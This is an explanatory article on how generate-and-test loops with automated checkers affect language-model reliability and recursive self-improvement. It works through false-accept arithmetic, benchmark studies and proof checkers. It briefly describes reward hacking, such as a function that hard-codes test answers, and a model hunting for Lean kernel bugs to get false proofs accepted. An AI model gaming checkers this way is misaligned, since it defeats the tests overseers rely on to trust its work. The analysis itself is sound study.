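# Recursive Self-Improvement Through Automated Verification: When Generate-and-Test Loops Make Language Models More Reliable

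## Generate-and-test loops and what it means for one to improve itself

In a generate-and-test loop, one program proposes many candidate answers to a problem, and another tests them and keeps the ones that pass. This is useful when checking an answer is easier than finding one, as with a sudoku or a combination lock. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, are well suited to proposing answers because they can write hundreds of attempts at a computer program or a mathematical proof in the time a person needs for one. Many of those attempts may be wrong, but a good test filters them out.

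In recursive self-improvement, a system improves itself in a way that also makes it better at producing the next improvement. This is more ambitious than a generate-and-test loop, which can work very well for years without improving itself. People often treat the two as one thing because current attempts at recursive self-improvement mostly run on generate-and-test loops.

### One pass of the loop

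Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The loop starts from a specification, which defines what counts as a correct result. The function should return the middle value in sorted order if the list has an odd number of entries, and the average of the middle two if it has an even number. It should also leave the caller's list unchanged.

The generator, here a language model, then writes candidates. Models pick their words partly at random, so ten requests produce ten somewhat different functions. One returns the middle entry without sorting the list. Another sorts, but returns the larger of the two middle entries when the list has an even length. A third is correct. The checker, which is whatever accepts, rejects or scores a candidate without a person, runs each function on a few prepared lists. The median of 3, 1, 2 must be 2, and the median of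 4, 1, 3, 2 must be 2.5. The first two functions fail and the third passes. The selection step returns a function that passed. If none did, the loop generates more candidates, often with the error messages added to the request.

A checker can accept a wrong candidate (a false accept) or reject a correct one (a false reject). A fourth function might be falsely accepted even though it sorts the caller's own list, which the specification forbids but no test checks. If a test requires the median of 0.1 and 0.2 to be exactly 0.15, a correct function will fail it, because ordinary computer arithmetic gives 0.15000000000000002. A worse case is a function that contains only a table of the test lists and their expected answers. It passes the check without doing the intended task, which is called gaming the checker, or reward hacking.

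Two numbers describe what the loop can achieve. Coverage, written pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k candidates is correct, whether or not anything picks it out. If each candidate is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so a model that is right one time in five has a correct answer somewhere among ten tries about 89% of the time. The other number is the precision ceiling, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. If one accepted function in ten is wrong, picking among the accepted ones gives a right answer 90% of the time, and drawing a million more candidates does not change that.

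*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves the word "verifier" for checkers with a guarantee of soundness, such as a program that checks formal proofs, and calls learned or prompted checkers without that guarantee "judges". Feedback can come from outside the model, by running code, checking a proof or measuring an experiment, or from the model grading its own candidates. The generation-verification gap is the amount by which a model's answers improve when they are filtered or reweighted using its own grades. A model that cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones has a gap of zero.

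*When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a generate-and-test loop that the company runs with each new release. The company gives the model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness tests. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup; by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

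### Right once and right every time

Reliability means getting a task right consistently, which is a stricter standard than getting it right once. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured the difference by testing 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, and they always succeeded at least once in four tries at a family. When the score required them to be right on every run and every variant, their average fell to 85.8%. For the weakest model, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 80 percentage points.

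Much of the drop for the top five follows from multiplying probabilities. If four independent answers are each right 97% of the time, all four will be right about 89% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a job with a hundred steps, each 97% reliable, finishes without an error only about one time in twenty. The 86% figure is not an estimate for easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one of five calibration models had already got wrong in four runs.

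These models evidently had the ability but applied it unevenly. In that situation, drawing several answers and discarding the failures can help, provided there is a way to identify the failures. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception, where extra reasoning time also helped much less than it did on text. Checking an answer about the steaming mugs would require counting them, which is the same task the model was given.

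### Better answers, better systems and better improvers

The loop can stop once it has selected a working median function. The user has a better answer, but the model is no better at writing median functions than it was before. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses the term local improvement for a change like this, which lasts for only one episode. Anthropic's speed test is also an example, even though it involves training code, because Claude makes the code faster without itself being changed.

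An update step makes the gain last by using the accepted results to change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or the system's code, tools or stored examples, so that later requests benefit. A developer might train the model on the functions that passed, or the system might save the median function in a library and call it next time. However, weight changes that a system makes for one user's session typically disappear when the session ends, as Chen and colleagues note, while changes to the prompts, tools and memory around the model can accumulate indefinitely.

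Still, this can go on for a thousand rounds without recursion, because the model gets better at writing functions while the procedure that improves it stays the same. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) calls a system's improvement recursive if a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. A system that rewrites its own test-writing routine so that the next round lets fewer bad updates through meets this criterion. So does one that builds itself a better code editor and then uses it on its own code. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of the same question in robotics, puts the distinction in symbols. If φₜ is the improvement process at round t, ordinary learning keeps φₜ₊₁ = φₜ however much the learner changes, while recursive improvement must change φ for the better.

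Even if a system gets better at finding improvements, its progress may not speed up, because the easy improvements go first and the remaining ones may get harder more quickly than the system gets better at finding them. In a later survey with the same main title as Chen and colleagues', *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones. The studies do not yet show that improvement reliably accelerates.

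### From proving changes to testing them

The idea of a machine that designs its own successors goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion." The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and adds that many people have since questioned it. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2007 established the meaning of recursive self-improvement as growth in a system's capacity to improve, rather than in its performance on tasks. Good's passage does not explain how a machine or a person would know that a new design was better than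 the old one.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a theoretical program that must prove a change to its own code is an improvement before making it. The program holds axioms describing its hardware, its code, what is known of its environment and a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. Part of the program searches for possible rewrites and proofs about them. It executes a rewrite only when a proof shows that switching now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Because leaving the code as it is includes the option of searching for something better, any rewrite the program accepts is the best available given its axioms and resources.

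Schmidhuber says that a Gödel machine must ignore improvements whose usefulness it cannot prove, either because the axioms are too weak or because time and memory run out. As a checker, it has no false accepts, so long as its axioms are true, but it has an enormous number of false rejects. Schmidhuber acknowledged in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that no practical implementation existed.

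Later researchers built systems that modify themselves without first proving that each change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such proof is impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. For example, a testing tool that helps a coding agent in one setup may confuse it in another. The system therefore edits its own code and tries each new version on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. This method accepts far more useful changes than requiring proof would, but it also accepts some that only look useful.

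It also rests on the assumption, which Zhang and colleagues state, that an agent that scores higher on coding problems is better at modifying code, and hence at modifying itself. This is plausible for a coding agent because improving itself is a coding task, but it would be much less plausible that getting better at translating poetry made a system better at improving itself. To test the assumption directly, researchers could give an early and a late version of the agent the same starting system and the same budget, then compare the improvements they come up with.

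### Who reviews the changes

Definitions of recursive self-improvement also differ in how much human involvement they allow. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts any process in which AI helps with its own research and development, producing better systems that then help more. Anthropic's definition is narrower: an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, which the company says has not happened yet. Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind used the looser sense in an interview published in November 2026, when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in his lab's recent progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes the approach as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug the next ones. The two companies could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about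 whether recursive self-improvement is under way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly proposes specifying how much human involvement there is and where it occurs.

Chen and colleagues distinguish three degrees of self-improvement. In the first, a person reviews each change, as when an engineer reads every function a coding assistant writes before adding it to a product. In the second, an automatic checker supplies the signal for improvement, and people audit the results and decide on release. For the median-writing model, an engineer might review the results of each training round before releasing the new version, without reading the individual functions. In the third, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes, and nobody reviews them. Nearly all the work in the survey falls under the second degree.

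The survey's clearest example of the third is a system called A-Evolve-Training. Over several weeks and four rounds, it ran the later stages of training for a language model with 30 billion weights, without human intervention. It proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, and used the evaluation results to select what to keep. Its result scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and placed eighth of roughly 4,000. People had still chosen the objective and set the limits on what the system could try, so the result depended on a good deal of human judgement even though nobody reviewed the individual steps.

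A loop can also use an outside checker and still count as self-improving. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) require that the process run without ongoing human annotation or correction and that each round build on the one before, but they allow separate verifiers, critics and teacher models.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it. This raises three questions about any loop of this kind. Can it run without continuous human review and still end up with correct results? What do people still have to do once they stop reading individual changes, given that somebody had to write the specification for the median and decide that a median was wanted? And which tasks have a checker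 that is practical to run thousands of times and accurate enough to rely on?

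## How much a checker raises reliability when it picks among many answers

If a loop doesn't change the model and returns the first answer the checker accepts, the reliability of that answer depends on three probabilities and on how many answers the loop can generate at most.

### The formula

Let p be the chance that a candidate is right, t the chance that the checker accepts a right candidate, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A candidate is then both right and accepted with probability a = tp, and both wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The checker therefore accepts any given candidate with probability

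s = a + f(1 − p)

With a budget of N independent candidates, the checker rejects all of them with probability (1 − s)^N. The loop then returns nothing, which counts as a failure. Otherwise it returns the first accepted candidate, which is right with probability a/s however many rejections came before it. Multiplying the two gives

success after N candidates = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the result is the same if the loop checks all N candidates and picks an accepted one at random. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the success rate levels off at a/s, the precision ceiling.

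Suppose a model gets the median function right one time in five, and the test suite accepts 95% of right functions and 2% of wrong ones. Then a = 0.19 and s = 0.206, so the ceiling on reliability is a/s, or 92%. Reliability is 83% with ten candidates and 91% with twenty. Coverage at twenty is 99%, so beyond that nearly every failure is a wrong function that passed the tests.

If the same test suite is used on a harder problem, one that the model gets right one time in a hundred, the ceiling on reliability drops to 32%. The suite still catches 98% of wrong candidates, but there are now 99 wrong candidates for every right one, so about two wrong candidates pass for each right one generated.

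This is easier to see in odds. The odds that an accepted candidate is right are

p/(1 − p) × t/f

so the checker multiplies the model's own odds by t/f, which is 47.5 in this example. That turns odds of 1 to 4 into about 12 to 1, but it turns 1 to 99 into only about 1 to 2. Getting from 1 to 99 all the way to 99 to 1 takes a ratio of 9,801. With t at 0.95, f would have to be about 1 in 10,000. The table gives the ceiling for some other combinations, with t at 0.95 throughout.

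| Chance a candidate is right (p) | Ceiling if f = 1 in 50 | Ceiling if f = 1 in 1,000 | Ceiling if f = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.9% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 20% | 92.2% | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| 5% | 71.4% | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 32.4% | 90.6% | 99.0% |

Harder tasks need more accurate checkers. When the probability p that a candidate is correct is small, the tolerable false-accept rate shrinks roughly in proportion to p. This is a problem because people most want to draw hundreds of candidates on tasks where the model is rarely right.

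If f is zero, as with a sound proof checker, the ceiling is 100% for any t above zero, and false rejects only increase the number of candidates needed. When f is above zero, a low t also lowers the ceiling, because a smaller share of the accepted answers are right.

Learned checkers have error rates far from those in the example. *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of research on noisy checkers, lists several. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, one language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A trained reward model called AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Put both into the formula with p = 0.2. With three candidates they tie, at about 32% success. With ten, the judge is at 38%, which is its ceiling, while the reward model is at 68% and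 still climbing towards 88%. (The reward model's wrong answers were artificially corrupted ones, which may be easier to catch, so the numbers illustrate the arithmetic and do not rank the two checkers.)

A trial with three candidates would therefore have shown no difference between them. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that this is a general problem. No matter how precisely we know a checker's results at small budgets, we usually can't tell from them whether larger budgets would bring no further improvement or eventually perfect accuracy.

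The same arithmetic applies to checkers that look for rare bad items. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates models that flag invented references in papers. If 2% of references are invented, only about 16% of the flags from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best independent checker, are correct.

### Coverage climbs while selection stalls

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) argued early on for generating many candidate answers. They sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from open models on school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming. They also made 250 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems reported on GitHub. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of those issues in one attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. On competitive programming, the small model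 Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000.

Coverage often rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples over several orders of magnitude, so each further gain of similar size required several times as many samples as the last. A curve of the form exp(ak^b), with a and b fitted to the data (this a is unrelated to the one above), described most of the results well.

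That is much slower than 1 − (1 − p)^k with a single value of p, because problems differ in difficulty. In Iyengar's example from the same data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, the larger collection behind MATH-500, 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would cover 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. The success formula also applies to only one task at a time, so getting a figure for a benchmark requires averaging it over tasks with different values of p.

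For mathematics without a proof checker, the extra coverage was very hard to use. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick the right answers by majority vote, by highest reward model score, and by a vote weighted by those scores. The best result rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Iyengar, using the same released samples, puts majority voting at about 43% and coverage at 98%.

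Majority voting fails here because it returns the model's most frequent answer, and more samples only establish more precisely which answer that is. If the right answer appears in 1% of samples and some wrong answer appears in 30%, the vote will be wrong however many samples are taken. The reasoning behind the right answers did provide usable evidence, though. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that led to correct answers on the school problems and found that more than 90% were valid, including most of those on problems the model rarely solved.

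Software tests did better than voting, but they also make errors. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had flaky tests, which can pass and fail the same code on different runs. Among the programming contest problems, 35 of 122 had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct. The 56% result also uses the same tests to choose a patch and to judge it, so any wrong patch that passes counts as a success, and measuring these false accepts requires a second, stricter check.

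### Weaker models and the price of a wrong answer

HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short Python problems with a few tests each, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are versions with many more tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original tests as the checker and the extended tests as the truth. For each model, they collected at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, then measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests also passed the extended ones. That share is the accuracy a model would reach with unlimited tries.

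Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted, and the relationship was nearly linear across model families. One program, written by the small model CodeGen-6B, was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, but it also truncated every number to an integer. It passed because the original tests contained only integers.

For several of the weaker models, the ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single try, so no number of samples could bring them level with GPT-4o using that checker. This is consistent with the SWE-bench result, where many tries by a cheap model beat single tries by better ones, because the outcome depends on how high the weak model's ceiling is. That ceiling has to be measured with something better than the checker itself.

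Iyengar reports that on HumanEval+, the chance that a wrong program passes the original tests rises with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models make subtler mistakes, but they also make fewer, and the ceiling on reliability depends on both. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and the tests never reject a right program. At these false-accept rates, 88% of the weak model's accepted programs would be right, compared with 97% of the strong model's.

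Stroebl and colleagues then penalized errors. A right program earned 1 point, returning nothing earned 0, and a wrong program that passed the checker lost between 0 and 8 points, depending on the penalty they set. The best number of tries was often below ten. With a 4-point penalty, it was five or fewer for all four models plotted from the Llama-3.1 and Code Llama families, and with a high enough penalty it was zero. When the penalty was low, the best number was sometimes much higher for the Code Llama and Command models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

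The number of tries matters so much, even though each new sample has the same chance of being right as the last, because a rejection is evidence about how hard the task is. Stroebl and colleagues model this with easy and hard tasks, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. Llama gets 87% of its tries right on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% on hard ones. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of wrong ones.

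On the first try, the loop has a 56% chance of returning a right program and an 11% chance of returning a wrong one. If the tests reject the first program, the chance that the task is easy falls from 58% to 17%, and a second rejection lowers it to 3%. A third try then has a 15% chance of producing a right program and a 21% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the loop should stop after two tries, even if compute is unlimited.

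Human checking of mathematical answers shows a similar rise. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped problems by how many attempts the model needed to produce both a pass and a failure, then had experts re-examine some of the accepted answers. The experts judged 28% of them to be false accepts for problems that took two attempts, 35% for those that took three or four, and 49% for those that took five to eight. Two language models given the same job put the last figure at 24% and 13%. Rao and colleagues were choosing answers to train on, so such errors would go into the next model.

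### Models that fail on the same problems

Mixing two models raises coverage when one is good at what the other fails at, but models mostly fail on the same problems. In Iyengar's analysis, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B come from different companies, yet their success rates across MATH problems have a correlation of 0.80. Mixing the two added 1.6 percentage points of coverage, compared with the 5 it would have added if their failures were independent. Much larger pools also leave some problems unsolved. Of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of software problems, 26 were not solved by any of the 175 systems submitted.

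Models also tend to make the same mistakes, which is worse for any method that relies on agreement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on two public collections of test results. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection and 60% on the other, at least roughly double what the baselines predicted. More accurate models agreed more in their errors. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between pairs drawn from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

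*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, though with 15 models some of that would be lucky guessing. A majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option.

### When more judges lower precision

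Judges can share errors in the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the main dataset, each judge had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority answer counted as the truth. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, then k judges are worth about

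k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli measured φ at 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of them would be worth 2.6.

Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would reach about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The real panel reached 72.0%, and its best member reached 71.8% alone. On two related datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, so unanimity is much weaker evidence than it looks. Panels can still be useful, because nobody knows which judge is best without labelled examples, and a panel can beat the average judge.

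Adding judges can also make things worse, and Iyengar gives the exact condition. Write T₁ and F₁ for the chances that a single call to a judge accepts a right and a wrong candidate, and Tₖ and Fₖ for the chances that a majority of k calls does. The ceiling depends on the checker only through the ratio t/f, so going from one call to k calls lowers it exactly when

Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁

that is, when voting raises false accepts by a larger factor than it raises correct accepts. An increase in false accepts is not enough by itself.

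In Iyengar's example, 60% of wrong answers are plausible enough to pass 75% of checker calls, and the other 40% pass only 5%. A single call therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers. A majority vote over many calls accepts all of the plausible ones and none of the others, so it accepts 60% of wrong answers. If 90% of right answers always pass and the rest never do, voting leaves t, the share of right answers accepted, at 90%. For a model that is right 40% of the time, voting lowers the ceiling from 56% to 50%.

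Repeated calls to real judges helped on one benchmark but not on another. Iyengar used stored verdicts from eight language-model judges, with each call going to one of the eight at random. On MATH-500, moving from one call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.026. A third of the wrong answers had been accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling and overall success barely changed, so the harm was mostly nine times as much checking for almost no benefit. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by 4.8 points at 64 candidates.

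### Taking the top score instead

Many systems do not accept or reject. They score every candidate and return the one with the highest score. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes this with two distributions, one for the scores of right answers and one for the scores of wrong answers. If Y is the score of a random right answer and H(y) is the share of all candidates that score below y, then the chance of success with N candidates is

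N × p × E[H(Y)^(N−1)]

where E is the average over right answers. Any of the N candidates can be the winner, it has to be right, and the other N − 1 have to score lower.

As the number of candidates N grows, the top-scoring candidate tends to have a higher score. Success then depends on the share of the very highest-scoring candidates that are right, rather than on the average quality of everything above a threshold. Take a model that is right 20% of the time and a checker with three grades: low, high and perfect. Of the right answers, 90% get a high grade and 10% a low one. Of the wrong answers, 90% get a low grade, 8% a high one and 2% a perfect one, perhaps by exploiting an error in the scoring. Accepting any answer graded high or perfect gives 66% success with ten candidates and levels off at 69% as N grows. Picking the top-graded answer gives 59% with ten candidates but only 15% with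 a hundred, because a hundred candidates probably include a wrong answer with a perfect grade.

A very strict threshold has the same weakness. If the loop accepted only perfect grades, it would never return a right answer. Dorner and colleagues prove that accept-or-reject and taking the top score reach the same accuracy as computing grows without limit and the threshold tightens with it. For the same average amount of computing, accept-or-reject does better under fairly weak assumptions, and they found the same in experiments with Qwen and Llama models on school and competition mathematics. Accept-or-reject can stop at the first acceptable answer, while taking the top score always requires generating all N.

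The comparison changes when the number of attempts is fixed. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that choosing the highest-scoring answer beat every fixed score threshold tested with two or more attempts. With sixteen attempts, the lead was 4.4 points. Empty results counted as failures, which favours a method that always returns an answer.

The same scoring method can work well on one subject and badly on another. Weaver combines the scores of many weak checkers. When Iyengar took its top-scoring candidate on MATH-500, that answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers selected by judges. On GPQA, Weaver's top-scoring candidate was right about 43% of the time, less often than an answer selected with a single call to a judge. Better scoring may help. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scores, repeated evaluation and separate criteria improve top-score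 selection on long agent tasks. Repeated evaluation should help most when a judge's errors vary between calls, and least when the judge accepts the same wrong answer every time.

### Setting the budget from a pilot

With a fixed budget, one can draw more candidates, add a second model, pay for more checking or change how strict the checker is. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, chooses among these options using data from a pilot, which typically has 8 to 64 candidates for each of a set of sample tasks. Each candidate has the checker's verdict and a label showing whether it is actually correct.

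SPLIT uses the pilot to estimate how difficulty varies between tasks, how often the checker makes each kind of error, and how strongly failures are correlated across models and across repeated calls to a judge. It then uses these estimates in the success formula, or the top-score version, to predict the success of each listed combination of models, candidates and checks, and chooses the combination with the highest prediction. On tasks outside the pilot, its choices came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best combination in hindsight, while every fixed rule that Iyengar tried fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one case.

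A checker can lower reliability when there is only one attempt per task. On SWE-bench Verified, filtering single attempts through a judge with a threshold of 0.5 cut success from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. SPLIT used no checker for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. Stopping once the checker accepts a candidate also saves attempts, since more candidates cannot improve an accept-or-reject result. Using the saved attempts on unsolved tasks added about half a point on programming contests.

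Comparing checkers alone takes less computation, because the gain can be estimated from one round of checking. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) made this estimate for 144 pairings of a generator and a checker. The estimates predicted the actual gains from redrawing rejected answers, and predicted them better with ten attempts than with three.

Choosing a budget takes far less data than proving how well it works. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, studied 185 sets of scored answers where the system returns the top-scoring one. In the typical set, ten candidates were enough to bring accuracy within about 3 points of its best. But the best point on a measured curve of accuracy against budget is partly due to luck. For 100 questions and 64 possible budgets, guaranteeing the whole curve to within 3 points at 95% confidence took 192,000 answers with a standard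 method and 79,133 with theirs. SPLIT needs less data because it only has to rank the options. On MATH, its worst prediction was off by 11 points on average, yet its choice was about half a point from the best because most of the error was common to all the options.

The pilot also has to resemble the real work. When Iyengar used the oldest SWE-bench systems to predict the success of later ones, every method's predictions were far too low if the pilot was small. SPLIT's advantage is less certain than the headline result suggests. On programming contest problems checked with real tests, it was not significantly better than always using the strongest model, and its large advantage on MATH was measured with a simulated checker.

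Most of the data is also old. Brown and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest model in Stroebl and colleagues' tests was GPT-4o. Iyengar's paper is from October 2026 but reuses these and other public collections instead of generating new answers. Current models solve nearly all short Python problems like those in HumanEval on the first try, so the specific ceilings and best numbers of tries no longer apply to them. The formula still applies with new values for p, t and f, and the Colombian law results suggest that shared errors persist. The values of f need the most care, because a test suite that seemed strict with last year's model may accept more of a stronger model's mistakes, which lowers the ceiling on problems the new model still rarely gets right.

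## Which tasks have a checker that is cheap and accurate enough

If a model gets a task right only one time in a hundred, the checker may have to reject all but one in ten thousand wrong answers, and be fast and cheap enough to run on hundreds of candidates. Proof checkers can do this for formal mathematics. For most other work, people have to choose between a fast, cheap check that misses errors and a slower or more expensive one that misses fewer.

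### From proof checkers to a model's own confidence

Chen and colleagues rank checkers from most to least reliable for use in a loop: proof checkers, running or measuring the candidate, learned judges, and the model's own confidence in its answer. The less reliable checkers apply to a wider range of tasks, since a model can state its confidence in any answer, while proof checkers work only on formal proofs. Systems with higher-ranked checkers have generally shown stronger self-improvement, though Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern and have not measured it.

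A proof checker confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Much AI work on mathematics uses Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs. A small program in Lean, called the kernel, does the final check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Lean to grade models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, taken from a collection of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A model has to prove each conjecture or its negation. It works in a sealed environment, and only the text of its proof leaves.

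A program called Comparator then confirms that the proved theorem is identical to the one set, that the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and that the kernel accepts the whole proof when checking it from scratch. A model therefore gains nothing by tampering with its copy of Lean or redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial. Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and its sandbox, and somebody has to check that the formal statement matches what people meant.

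Kernels do have bugs. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe one that the developers fixed in July. It let a malicious program inside a submission make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one, even under Comparator. Nanoda, an independently written checker, did not have this bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that one proof could exploit both this bug and a separate one in nanoda. Other Lean release notes describe another kernel bug, and nanoda also accepted the false proof that exploited it. A model that makes only unintentional mistakes is very unlikely to write the kind of program that the July bug required. The false-accept rate for such a model is practically zero, but a model that searches for exploitable bugs might find one.

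Full proof checking also limits how far a calculation can go. Erdős problem 647 asks whether any number above 24 meets a certain condition on the divisors of the numbers below it. Ordinary computer searches, run outside any proof kernel, have ruled out every number up to 10¹², and up to about 9 × 10¹⁸ with a mathematical shortcut. Mian and Siddique (2026), in *A Kernel-Checked Exclusion Certificate for Erdős Problem 647*, had the kernel check everything, which meant replaying nearly 6.7 million factorizations, and ruled out numbers up to 10⁹.

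Some checkers run or measure the candidate, through software tests, timings, simulations or laboratory experiments. This works for far more tasks than proof does, but a pass only means that the candidate behaved correctly in the cases tried. Learned judges can grade work that can't be run, such as an essay. Chen and colleagues report that these judges agree with people about 80% of the time, and that they are biased towards longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own writing.

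A model's own confidence takes almost no effort to collect, but it cannot catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which models from three providers spent ten rounds criticising and revising their own work. The amount of substantive change fell by 55% over the rounds, and a single outside check in the third round was enough to get the models making substantive changes again.

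The ranking compares kinds of checker, so a good judge can still be more accurate than a poor test suite. The AceMath reward model, tested on artificial errors, had a much lower false-accept rate than the original HumanEval tests had on GPT-4o's programs. Anyone building a loop therefore has to measure how accurate their own checker is.

### Wei's five conditions

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, a 2025 essay, lists five conditions that make it easy to train AI on a task:

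- Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how checkable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. He expects AI to solve, within a few years, any solvable problem that meets all five conditions. One example is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. A program can quickly confirm that the eleven fit without overlapping and rank the attempts by the size of the outer hexagon.

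Wei's main evidence is that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past decade met the first four conditions, and AI has solved most of them. But he also says a benchmark that failed those conditions would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. The claim is also difficult to refute because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", and any unsolved task might be impossible.

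Alperen Keles, in a blog post, offers prime factorization as a counterexample. To check an answer, a computer multiplies the proposed primes and compares the result with the original number. But a wrong answer gives no hint of how close it was, so a model has little to learn from. Keles concludes that AI improves where progress is checkable, which is a stricter requirement than being able to check the final answer. (He also says that no known method is essentially better than brute force. That is wrong, because sieve methods factor large numbers vastly faster than trying every divisor.)

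This is a good objection to the law as Wei states it, but not to the full list of conditions, because the fifth already requires a ranking. Wei relaxes that condition by noting that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples gives a graded score. But averaging would help with factoring only if the model sometimes succeeded on numbers of the size in question.

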